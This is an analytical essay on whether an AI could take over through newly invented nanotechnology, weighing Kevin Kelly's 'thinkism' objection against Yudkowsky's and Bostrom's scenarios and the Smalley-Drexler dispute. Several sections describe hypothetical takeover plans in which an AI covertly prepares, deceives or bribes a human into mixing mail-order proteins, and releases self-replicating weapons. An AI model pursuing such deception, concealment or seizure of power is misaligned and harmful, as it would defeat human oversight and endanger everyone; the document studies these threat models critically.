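# The "Thinkism" Objection: Physical Limits on AI Takeover Through New Inventions

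## The takeover scenario that depends on new inventions

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence with aims that its makers did not intend gains lasting control over humanity. Writers who worry about this mostly have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science and strategy. Such a system would begin as software on hardware that belongs to someone else, with no soldiers or factories. Anyone who expects it to win must therefore explain how it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term, writes that once an AI has that lead, "Any attempt to stop it will fail", in a passage that circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.

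An AI might gain the lead in two broad ways. On the invention route, it wins with a weapon or production technology that it invents itself. The usual candidate is molecular nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines by putting molecules in exact places. On the capacity route, the AI wins with weapons, robots, factories and institutions that already exist or that people have already automated. The two routes overlap somewhat, because an AI on the invention route would still need laboratories, couriers and electricity to get started, and an AI that seized an army would presumably improve some of its weapons. They differ in whether the AI's victory depends on the new invention.

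The difference matters mostly because a takeover through new inventions could happen faster and with less warning. Armies and robot factories take years to build and are hard to hide. An invention that starts in a few rented laboratories might go from idea to weapon in days, before anyone outside noticed. Critics reply that inventing things takes experiments and apparatus as well as thought. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, named the belief that thought alone is enough "thinkism".

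### The scenario that Kelly quoted

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his website The Technium, Kelly quoted the story he was objecting to. The story describes a complete plan in one sentence.

The scenario opens with a smarter-than-human AI absorbing all the unused computing power on the Internet "in a matter of hours". More hardware lets it think faster or run more copies of itself. In "a few more hours" it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists had long wanted to predict the shape from the chain. The AI needs to do something closer to the reverse, which is to find chains that will fold into parts suited to a job it wants done.

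The AI then emails separate rush orders to a dozen online laboratories that synthesise peptides (short protein chains), and FedEx delivers the peptides two days later. Someone not identified in the quoted sentence mixes them together, and they assemble themselves into a first nanodevice, which takes instructions through sound and "can build more advanced nanotechnology". Each generation of machinery then builds a better one.

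The two feats of thought take hours and the delivery takes two days, so the longest step in the story is already a physical one. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a text from the same school of thought, estimates how fast such a mind might run. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the computer chips of the time ran at around two billion cycles a second. On that basis, a millionfold speed-up in thinking should be physically possible, and a subjective year would then pass in 31 seconds. At that rate, the two-day wait for FedEx would amount to some 5,500 years of thought. The story's plausibility depends heavily on whether thousands of years of reflection can replace the trials that a human laboratory would run in the meantime.

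Kelly credited the passage only to "Singularitans", people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world soon afterwards. It very probably came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving machines far surpass human intelligence.

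The evidence for the attribution is circumstantial but fairly good. Alongside the scenario, Kelly quoted a line from the institute's essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*. *What is the Singularity?*, which a blogger reposted without credit, opens with a definition that the website Explaining the Future attributes to the institute. It also describes a new AI acquiring much of the computing power on "the then-current Internet", where Kelly's sentence has "the then-existent Internet". But it doesn't mention the mail-order proteins, so this doesn't establish who wrote the sentence. The idea is Yudkowsky's. In a 2008 book chapter, he told the same story at greater length, guessed that the sequence would take about a week, and admitted that he was making it up as an illustration. Bostrom later credited him with it.

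That chapter also explains most clearly why nanotechnology is central to the scenario. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to move matter on a large scale at roughly its own speed. Molecular machines suit this purpose because their basic operations are fast. They could also build copies of themselves from the material around them, without a special supply of precision parts, because atoms of the same kind are interchangeable and found everywhere. Once an AI had such machines, he thought, events would move on its timescale.

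### Yudkowsky's lower bound

The version people now argue about comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with at least human-level ability in every area) will kill everyone. In its scenario, an AI gets access to the Internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that send back the corresponding proteins. It bribes or persuades a human, who doesn't know he is dealing with an AI, to mix them in a beaker. The mixture forms a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of stiff, diamond-like carbon that copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. These spread around the world on the jet stream, enter people's bloodstreams, and attack at a preset time.

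Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario adds an accomplice and a weapon to the one in Kelly's 2008 essay. The earlier scenario ended with a tool that could build better tools, but this one has to continue until there are enough machines to reach every human being. Yudkowsky also drops the timetable and doesn't estimate how many days any of it would take.

Yudkowsky calls the story his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. A lower bound is a value that a quantity cannot fall below, and the quantity here is the power of a superintelligence. He claims that a superintelligence could do at least this much, since a human thought of it, and that this would be enough to defeat humanity. He does not predict that it would use diamondoid bacteria. The objection that a real AI would hardly bother with a beaker of proteins therefore doesn't refute his argument, because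 a better plan would only strengthen his conclusion.

The argument has a weak point, because a lower bound holds only if the scenario supporting it can actually happen. *AGI Ruin* relies on two bounds, which need different kinds of support. One concerns the physics, where Yudkowsky appeals to "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology should at least be able to do once it exists. The other concerns what an AI could bring about starting with today's laboratories and without being caught. Even if the physics is right and diamondoid machines could work, it would still be uncertain whether anything could get from mail-order proteins to the first such machine. If that path were closed, the nanotechnology story would no longer set a lower bound on the AI's power, and a defender would need another story that did.

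Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without a planet-sized computer. Yudkowsky treats this objection as already beaten, remarking that one hears it less since AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AI did overcome an obstacle that people had cited as serious. But AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given chain, while the plan requires a set of new proteins that together build a programmable factory.

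The fullest recent treatment of the physical side of the case is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement's page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* starts with living things. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build almost any protein from coded instructions. Self-copying micro-factories are therefore possible. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that biology is only a lower bound on what can be built. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, and evolution is a poor way to search for better designs. By their figures, even a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent needs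 768 generations, on average, to spread through a population of 100,000.

This shows that small self-copying machines don't violate any law of physics, but it shows less about diamondoid ones. Evolution may have failed to produce those because it searches badly or because they are very hard to make, and the evidence fits both explanations equally well.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a forecast by the physicist Richard Feynman as a success for arguments from biology. In a 1959 lecture, Feynman calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books ever written would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA stores a bit in about fifty atoms. The direction of his forecast was right, but more than sixty years later, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own numbers, a two-terabyte memory card holds about one fifty-seventh of that information in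 a storage element nearly five times as wide. Knowing that such density was possible still left decades of engineering to do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI would do the engineering much faster. They concede that it would have to spend some time on physical tests, but they expect the delay to be no great hindrance.

### Bostrom on nanotechnology and on hijacked weapons

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, often cited for its nanotechnology scenario, covers both routes. It describes a takeover in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. The AI then becomes better than they are at improving it, and its abilities grow rapidly. In the third phase it prepares in secret, and in the fourth it acts in the open. This last phase might begin with a "strike" that removes human opposition, using a weapon that the AI has perfected and secretly deployed beforehand. If the weapon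 can copy itself, the first stockpile "could be microscopic". In Bostrom's example, nanofactories all over the globe produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at a set moment.

He retells Yudkowsky's mail-order plan in a separate box. Two of its five steps require superhuman research ability: designing the proteins, and working up from the first crude device to advanced nanotechnology. He thinks human intelligence is enough for the other three, which include finding a gullible person on the Internet. He offers the details only as illustration and warns readers not to fix on them.

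Bostrom gives less space to the capacity route, in which a superintelligence might gain power by hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets, biasing the flow of information, or "hacking into human-made weapon systems". He writes that such scenarios would "obviate the need for the superintelligence to invent new weapons technology", but that they "may be unnecessarily slow" compared with scenarios in which the AI builds its own infrastructure with manipulators that work at molecular speed. He ranks the routes by speed, assuming that fast molecular manipulators can be built, and if they can't, only the slower methods would remain.

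Bostrom groups the abilities an AI might use into six "superpowers", including technology research, hacking and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI with the technology research superpower would thus outdo all human laboratories together. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal in the long line of animals before humans without any such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer may compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, with greater intelligence but no matching gain in power.

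### Knowledge, fabrication and scale

Every version of the invention scenario requires three separate conditions to hold, and evidence for one gives little reason to believe the others.

The AI needs to know a design that would work if somebody built it. Critics most dispute how much of this knowledge can come from reasoning and existing data. Yudkowsky accepts in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could practise building nanotechnology through a million failed attempts. An AI that managed to build it would have to generalise from easier problems to one on which it had never trained. The strongest form of the scenario assumes a one-shot design, which works the first time it is built, with little or no prior experiment.

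It also needs fabrication, because a correct design is useless until something can make the first device. The mail-order plan uses protein synthesis firms because they already exist and take orders from strangers. But these firms ship proteins in a vial, and the plan's later stages call for diamond-like solids. Getting from one to the other requires a chain of intermediate machines, each able to make the next. Bostrom himself notes that an engineering AI might need skill at obtaining materials and handling unexpected bugs and malfunctions.

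Finally, the AI must make enough devices, soon enough, to overcome all opposition, since one working device threatens nobody. If the devices can copy themselves, sixty doublings turn one into about a billion billion, which would weigh roughly a tonne if each weighed as much as a typical bacterium. This takes two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one doubling a day, which is closer to the pace of algae. Both figures assume that energy and raw materials never run short.

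A rough sum puts the three together:

*total time = thinking time + (rounds of trial × time per round) + (doublings × doubling time)*

In the story that Kelly quoted, thinking takes a few hours and a single round of trial takes two days. If the device failed ninety-nine times before it worked, and nothing else changed, the trials alone would take 200 days. Running many trials side by side would shorten this, except where the design of one trial depends on the result of another. Faster thinking reduces the thinking time almost to nothing and may well reduce the number of rounds, but it does not speed up physical steps such as courier delivery.

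A longer total time would not necessarily prevent a takeover. An AI that could keep its work secret might be willing to wait a year, and Bostrom's phase of covert preparation has no deadline. But every extra round of experiments requires more orders, more equipment and more people handling strange materials, so someone is more likely to notice.

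## Kevin Kelly's argument that thinking is not enough, and the replies

Kelly posted *Thinkism* on The Technium on 29 September 2008. He was answering people who hoped that a superintelligence would arrive in time to save their lives, not writing about AI takeover. He singled out the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 97. Kurzweil would reach that age in 2045, and he expected a smarter-than-human AI to arrive by then and cure death soon afterwards. Kelly admired Kurzweil but thought that people with such hopes confused intelligence with work.

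The essay is informal, but its argument comes to roughly this:

1. Many important problems depend on facts that nobody knows, and no amount of reading or reflection will reveal them.
2. Finding those facts takes experiments.
3. Many experiments take a long time for physical reasons, because the thing under study changes slowly or because somebody must first build a large apparatus.
4. Computer simulations do not remove the delay, because researchers must still check them against the real thing at its own pace.
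5. Therefore a superintelligence would not make instant discoveries when it appeared, and "you can relax".

Ageing is Kelly's best example. He doubts that any intelligence could learn from the existing literature how a cell ages, or how telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes) fall off. Cells have a slow metabolism, so experiments on them take days, months or years. Researchers would have to wait about thirty years to confirm directly that a treatment adds thirty years to a human life.

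His other examples are weaker. A particle collider takes years to build but produces data very quickly once it runs, so the delay is in the construction. Kelly also overstates his case when he writes that without a collider even physicists a thousand times smarter "will know nothing new". Theorists sometimes find something new in old measurements, as Einstein did with the orbit of Mercury. Kelly also denies that an AI could have working fusion "in a day" by thinking about all past fission experiments. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it leaves open whether the AI could do it in five years.

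In his essay on The Technium, Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in the composition of the universe that would prevent people from making a machine as smart as a human. He thinks a smarter one is probably possible too, perhaps long before 2045. He has "no doubt" that such an AI would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would ask.

Given those concessions, "you can relax" does not follow. Kelly opens by telling readers not to worry in their lifetimes, but he argues only against discoveries in "the minute, hour, day or year" after the AI appears. Even the year is a guess, since none of his premises contains a figure. If human scientists would need fifty years to develop some technology and an AI made the work ten times faster, it would take five years, which is not instant but is still soon enough to worry about. The argument is also somewhat weaker for weapons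 than for medicine, because an attacker does not have to show, as a doctor does, that the product is safe over decades. If its premises hold, the argument does undermine the timetable of hours and days in the story Kelly quoted.

### What Kelly added in 2017

Kelly returned to the subject in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which *Wired* published in April 2017 under the title *The AI Cargo Cult*. Thinkism is the last of five assumptions he rejects there. The others are that AI is getting smarter exponentially, that it will become general-purpose, that silicon can support human intelligence, and that intelligence can grow without limit. He also withdraws a concession he made in 2008, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. AI has since become much more general than he expected, but his point about experiments doesn't depend on that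 forecast.

Kelly also argues that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. He extends his objection to thinkism to AI research itself, arguing that an AI would need data and trial and error as well as hard thought to invent a smarter AI. That seems right, though the extension is weaker than the original argument. Experiments on software run at the speed of computers, not cells, so AI research may be one of the fields where physical delays matter least.

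The tone also changes in the conclusion, where Kelly admits that he could be wrong, puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", and supports work on making AI friendly. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which people should prepare for without basing their other plans on it. This claim about probability is easier to defend than telling people not to worry.

### How much a mind could infer from little data

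*Think Twice* (2013), a long direct reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into two questions: how much evidence a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than human scientists run them. A blogger reposted the reply on 31 January 2013 without naming its author, so the original may be a little older.

*Think Twice* cites inventions that people could have made long before they did. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but for most of that time nobody made a microscope. This is decent evidence that better thinkers could do more with what people already know. It is hard to say how much more, because we know only in hindsight which pieces mattered, and a working balloon would still have taken some attempts.

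*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half of the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits of information. In principle, 168 bits can distinguish 2^168 possibilities, a 51-digit number, so the result is less surprising than it looks. It also depended on the viewers already knowing Napoleon's face. The pixels only had to distinguish it from other faces the viewers knew, and nobody could have learned what he looked like from the image alone.

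Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim of this kind in *That Alien Message*, a short story published in May 2008, four months before Kelly's essay. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second. After about six weeks people have a single grid of 4,194,304 bits, and the next one arrives ten years later. They work out that the grids are pictures of a world with different physics, and by the third they know the basics of its laws of motion. They are living in a simulation, and they eventually acquire nanotechnology by tricking its slow-witted makers into mixing some mail-order proteins. The exchange takes three days for the makers and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster.

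Yudkowsky then argues that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not yet as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that inference has a theoretical limit, since one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But a few megabytes contain millions of bits, and he thinks human scientists are nowhere near the limit.

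titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, answered the webcam claim in April 2023. The answer grants that a few frames could reveal a lot, including that objects exist in three dimensions and that they can accelerate. After that the returns fall off fast, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A large file may contain very little information about the question at hand.

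Newton's law of gravitation is a good test because it holds that any two masses attract each other, and a video of apples contains no usable sign of this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of under three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. titotal calculates that the attraction would move them by the width of one atom in ten seconds. The correct figure is nearer a dozen atoms, because titotal's acceleration is about ten times too small, but no webcam could detect that either. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

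The frames would also fit many rival theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything. titotal illustrates the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by software that has no law of gravitation. An AI that deduced general relativity from these pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

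The two writers disagree less than it first appears. titotal argues that the AI would not consider general relativity fairly likely, while Yudkowsky's claim, as worded, is only that the theory would be on the AI's list. Yudkowsky may be right, because the accelerating spaceship is close to the thought that started Einstein toward his theory, and a very strong mathematician might get there too. But someone building a working device needs to know which theory on the list is true. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans read their makers' physics papers before they design anything, and learn more from the experiments in them than the makers had.

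titotal concedes that a real AI would have far more to go on than a few frames, and that it could draw conclusions from existing experiments much faster than people did. It would presumably start with the whole scientific literature. For the invention route, then, the issue is whether that literature already contains the particular measurements that a given design needs.

### Amdahl's law and the shopping trip

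Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They accept that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on travel by horse. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. Computer scientists call the rule behind this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

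*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that can be sped up, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes. For the shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, so *S* = 1/(1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5, and the trip takes 72 minutes instead of three hours. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster, because the hour in the shop would remain.

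In research, thinking corresponds to the travel, and physical work corresponds to the hour in the shop. If thinking took up half of a ten-year project, an AI with infinitely fast thought would still need five years. If it took up 90 percent, the AI would need one year, and at 99 percent about five weeks. The AI could finish in two days, as in the mail-order story, only if physical work took up no more than about 0.05 percent of the ten years.

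Amdahl's law treats the physical part as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this, arguing that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results". If better thinking also makes the physical part *e* times shorter, the formula becomes *S* = 1/((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*), and *S* approaches *e*/(1 − *p*) when thought is extremely fast. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. If the experiments ran one after another and made up all the physical work, *e* would be 100, and the ten-year project that was half thinking would take 18 days. The estimate depends heavily on *e*, which nobody has measured for a superintelligence, and the hundredfold figure is only a suggestion.

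### Six ways to do without slow experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways that thought can replace or speed up tests. Each works under certain conditions, which a new kind of technology may not meet.

Thinking helps most when it shows that earlier observations already contain the answer, because then nobody needs to run the test. Yudkowsky and Soares point to AIs that learn to pilot robots, sometimes purely in simulation. This works because engineers already understand motors and joints well enough to simulate them. If nobody has made the relevant measurement, analysis cannot supply the result, as with the attraction between titotal's apples.

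A clever researcher may instead find a faster test that is just as reliable. *Think Twice* proposes replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, which would allow thousands of trials in the time of one. This works for questions whose answer doesn't depend on size, but ageing is harder to test quickly. A blood marker might replace decades of waiting, but only after someone had compared it with how people actually aged. Old medical records may or may not be enough for that comparison.

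Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace one slow, reliable test. If a test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority result of 101 independent runs is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. This works only if the runs' errors are independent. If every run uses mouse cells to predict what happens in humans, and mice differ from humans in a way that matters, more runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. Laboratories already run many experiments in parallel. *Think Twice* describes a machine that carries out 1,536 chemical experiments at once, with 23 nanolitres of each compound. A warehouse of such machines would allow a very wide search, but someone would have to build it first, and each batch would still take as long as its reaction takes.

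Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest running many complicated tests together and relying on abundant thought to untangle the data. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 ingredients is toxic, ten simultaneous tests on mixtures can find it, as long as each ingredient goes into a different combination of the ten. But this assumes that the ingredients don't affect one another, as parts of cells and machines constantly do. A thousand ingredients form 499,500 pairs, and if any pair might be harmful when neither member is, ten tests are far too few.

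Another suggestion is to build devices that do the experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether one could order a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug one wanted to try, or a bacterium that took instructions from an AI by radio, without slow humans in between. But the radio-controlled bacterium would itself be an invention, and getting it to work would require experiments at the old speed. That might be well worth doing in a programme lasting years, but it would do little for a plan that allows two days. In the comments under *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong, one reader gives particle accelerators as the best current example of equipment that has improved far more slowly than computer chips, and expects the slowest parts of a civilization to hold back the rest.

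Finally, a designer can take the ten best guesses, build something that works whichever of them is true, and skip the tests. Engineers often do this, and it is sensible when there are few possibilities, but the number of situations the design must handle grows quickly. A design that depends on three unknown facts, each with ten possible answers, must work in 1,000 situations. With six such facts, it must work in a million. The approach also fails if the truth is not among the guesses.

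### The genome, space probes, satellite clocks and relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares support their list with cases from the history of science and engineering. One is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, where they say people kept noticing bottlenecks and removing them. By their figures, planners expected the project to take fifteen years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They add that most of the mapping happened in the final two years. The work did accelerate sharply, but their dating is a little late, since the project announced a draft of roughly 90 percent of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it finished.

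Even so, finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen made the whole project only about 1.15 times faster than planned. The late acceleration also came from improved methods and equipment, which scientists had spent years developing. Faster thinkers might have designed the better equipment sooner, but they would still have had to build and test it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because a test costs them almost nothing, while the builders of a probe work carefully to get it right before launch and pack it with instruments that they can use for new experiments later. This shows that people think harder when tests are expensive. But those builders also test components and whole spacecraft at length on the ground, so they run many of their experiments where it is cheaper instead of doing without them.

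Yudkowsky and Soares use GPS as their example of building around uncertainty. General relativity implies that a clock in orbit runs at a different rate from one on the ground. They write that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The actual arrangement was slightly different. A forerunner of the GPS satellites, launched in 1977, carried a correction for relativity that controllers could switch on from the ground. They let the clock run uncorrected for about twenty days, found that it drifted almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched the correction on. The precaution was useful because it saved the engineers from having to launch a second satellite. But they still ran the experiment, and they had to allow for only two possibilities, each described by a precise theory.

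Yudkowsky and Soares write that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919 and found that the sun's gravity had bent their light. They think this delay held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not, and careful thinkers could see that it was right. They argue that scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect themselves against hindsight bias and cheating, and that a better reasoner would not need this protection.

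The eight years seem to be counted from 1911, before Einstein had finished the theory. He completed it in November 1915, so the real wait was about three and a half years. In 1911 he had already predicted that the sun would bend starlight, but his figure was about half the one the finished theory gives. He found the mistake by thinking further, without any eclipse, which is the sort of thing Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But a device built on the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two, and Einstein had no way of knowing this at the time.

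They also mention faster tests that a more capable civilization could have used, such as clocks on satellites, which would have settled the matter in less than a day. But that assumes the civilization already has satellites, and in 1915 the test would have required decades of rocket engineering first.

Relativity is also an unusually favourable example, because a short set of equations covers every case and one good measurement can support the whole theory. A machine, by contrast, has many parts that can each fail in a different way. As titotal points out, Einstein could check his equations against Mercury because astronomers had followed the planet through telescopes for centuries. An AI designing diamond-like molecular machines could draw on a great deal of ordinary chemistry, but it would have no record of how such machines behave, because nobody has built one.

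## The dispute between Smalley and Drexler over molecular assemblers

People have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could build molecular assemblers. The best-known argument was between K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed them, and Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Smalley's objection goes further than Kelly's view that inventions take time however clever the inventor is, because Smalley thought this invention would never work. If he was right, no intelligence could build the diamond-like machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, however fast its research.

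### What Drexler proposed

Drexler published the basic idea in 1981 and popularized it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book described molecular assemblers, devices that would build structures by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes these as very small, mobile machines that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, described a factory instead. According to GiveWell, Drexler considers his analysis of the mobile assemblers less certain than his analysis of the factory. This is a problem for the takeover stories, because "diamondoid bacteria" that drift around the world resemble the mobile assemblers much more than the factory.

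Drexler briefly described the factory in an exchange of letters with Smalley, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* with an introduction by Baum (2003). In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and chemists rely on some sites being more reactive than others to get the right bonds. In Drexler's factory, a conveyor would carry each reactive molecule to a positioning device, which would press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece. The molecule would react there because it could not reach anywhere else. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. The smallest devices would make small parts, and larger devices would join these into bigger ones. The whole factory would fit on a desk and make products large enough to pick up, including more factories.

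Heat makes every small object shake, which might seem to rule out such precision. A standard formula gives the typical error in the position of an arm's tip:

*error = √(k_B × T / k_s)*

Here *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k_s* is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would be off by about 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre), about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer would be off by more than the full distance. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's 1981 statement that thermal vibrations are usually a modest fraction of the distance between atoms. That holds for stiff structures, which is why the designs use materials like diamond.

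Small machines would also run fast. An arm one metre long that moves at a metre per second takes a second to travel its own length, while an arm a million times smaller takes a millionth of a second at the same speed. The material a machine handles in each cycle is roughly proportional to its mass, so a kilogram of the small machines would process a million times as much per second as a kilogram of the large ones. Drexler expected well-chosen reactions to run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

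### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley attacked the idea in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. He answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive. The extracts that Hal Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list contain the core of Smalley's argument.

Smalley imagined a robot that places up to a billion atoms a second. (At that rate, one robot would need about 19 million years to build 12 grams of diamond, so any useful scheme requires enormous numbers of them.) An atom's bonds depend on the exact positions of all the atoms around it. Smalley reasoned that to insert one atom, the robot would also have to control the neighbouring atoms, with a separate arm for each. The arms are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit in the working space, which is about one nanometre across. Smalley called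 this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the robot often could not release it in the right spot. He considered both problems fundamental.

In an open letter of April 2003, Drexler replied that no proposal of his had such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules rather than single atoms, and the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to one another, so they don't each need a finger. Enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Freitas and Merkle, who have developed Drexler's ideas in detail, likewise argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that if sticky fingers were a fundamental problem, no set of reactions could build a useful range of precise molecules, but the ribosome does.

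Merkle and a colleague had also calculated how a tool might release an atom it carries. *Is the Revolution Real?*, a reply to Smalley from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes the result. The tool holds a reactive carbon atom by a double bond and inserts it into a pair of atoms on a diamond surface. One of the double bond's two components, the pi bond, holds only while its two ends stay aligned. The tool twists by 90 degrees, which breaks the pi bond, and then pulls away, which breaks the other component and leaves the carbon atom on the surface. This is a good answer to the sticky fingers problem for one reaction, though only in a calculation.

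Smalley's picture of fingers was somewhat understandable, because the popular account of assemblers described them as bonding atoms into patterns. Drexler's defenders still sometimes talk this way. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, describe mechanosynthesis as "directly moving atoms to the correct location" and compare it to placing individual Lego bricks. But Drexler was right on this narrow question, because the technical proposal doesn't depend on gripping single atoms.

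### Smalley's dilemma about water

By July 2003 Smalley had still not answered, and Drexler wrote again in *Toward closure*. The full exchange appeared in December. Smalley took Drexler's denial as agreement that fingers would never work, and argued that larger building blocks would need even more fingers. He accepted that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but thought this left Drexler with two bad options.

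If the assembler used water, as living things do, it could not make anything chemically unstable in water. Biology makes a vast range of things, but it can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and without these nobody can build a radio or a laser. The assembler would also need a supply of enzymes, a way to pick the right one, and a way to notice when one was damaged. If the assembler did without water, it would need a dry chemistry as selective as that of enzymes, which Smalley called a vast area that "has eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to explain this chemistry.

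Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. A factory that delivers molecules to exact places avoids most wrong reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, whereas an enzyme in water has to recognise the right molecule among many. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. The factory could also hold the two reacting molecules in the best orientation while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes without enzymes, in solutions or from hot vapours, and Drexler proposed to add control over the position of molecules to this chemistry.

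Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that a reaction would happen when a robot arm pushed two molecules together, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions. Describing the positions of 20 atoms takes 60 numbers, while a rigid arm controls only six, three for position and three for orientation. Smalley concluded that the tip of the arm would need something very like an enzyme to guide the atoms, which in turn would need a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably under mechanical control. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children" with stories of self-replicating robots. The New Atlantis, a magazine on technology and society, wrote that the two men seemed to be talking past each other.

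Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute pointed out that Zaks and Klibanov had reported in 1984 that many enzymes work in organic solvents without water, and that some can act on vapours with no liquid at all. So an enzyme-like tool doesn't have to be wet. This is still some way from a tool that builds diamond, because cells had made these natural enzymes in water, and the institute named no hard material that any of them had produced.

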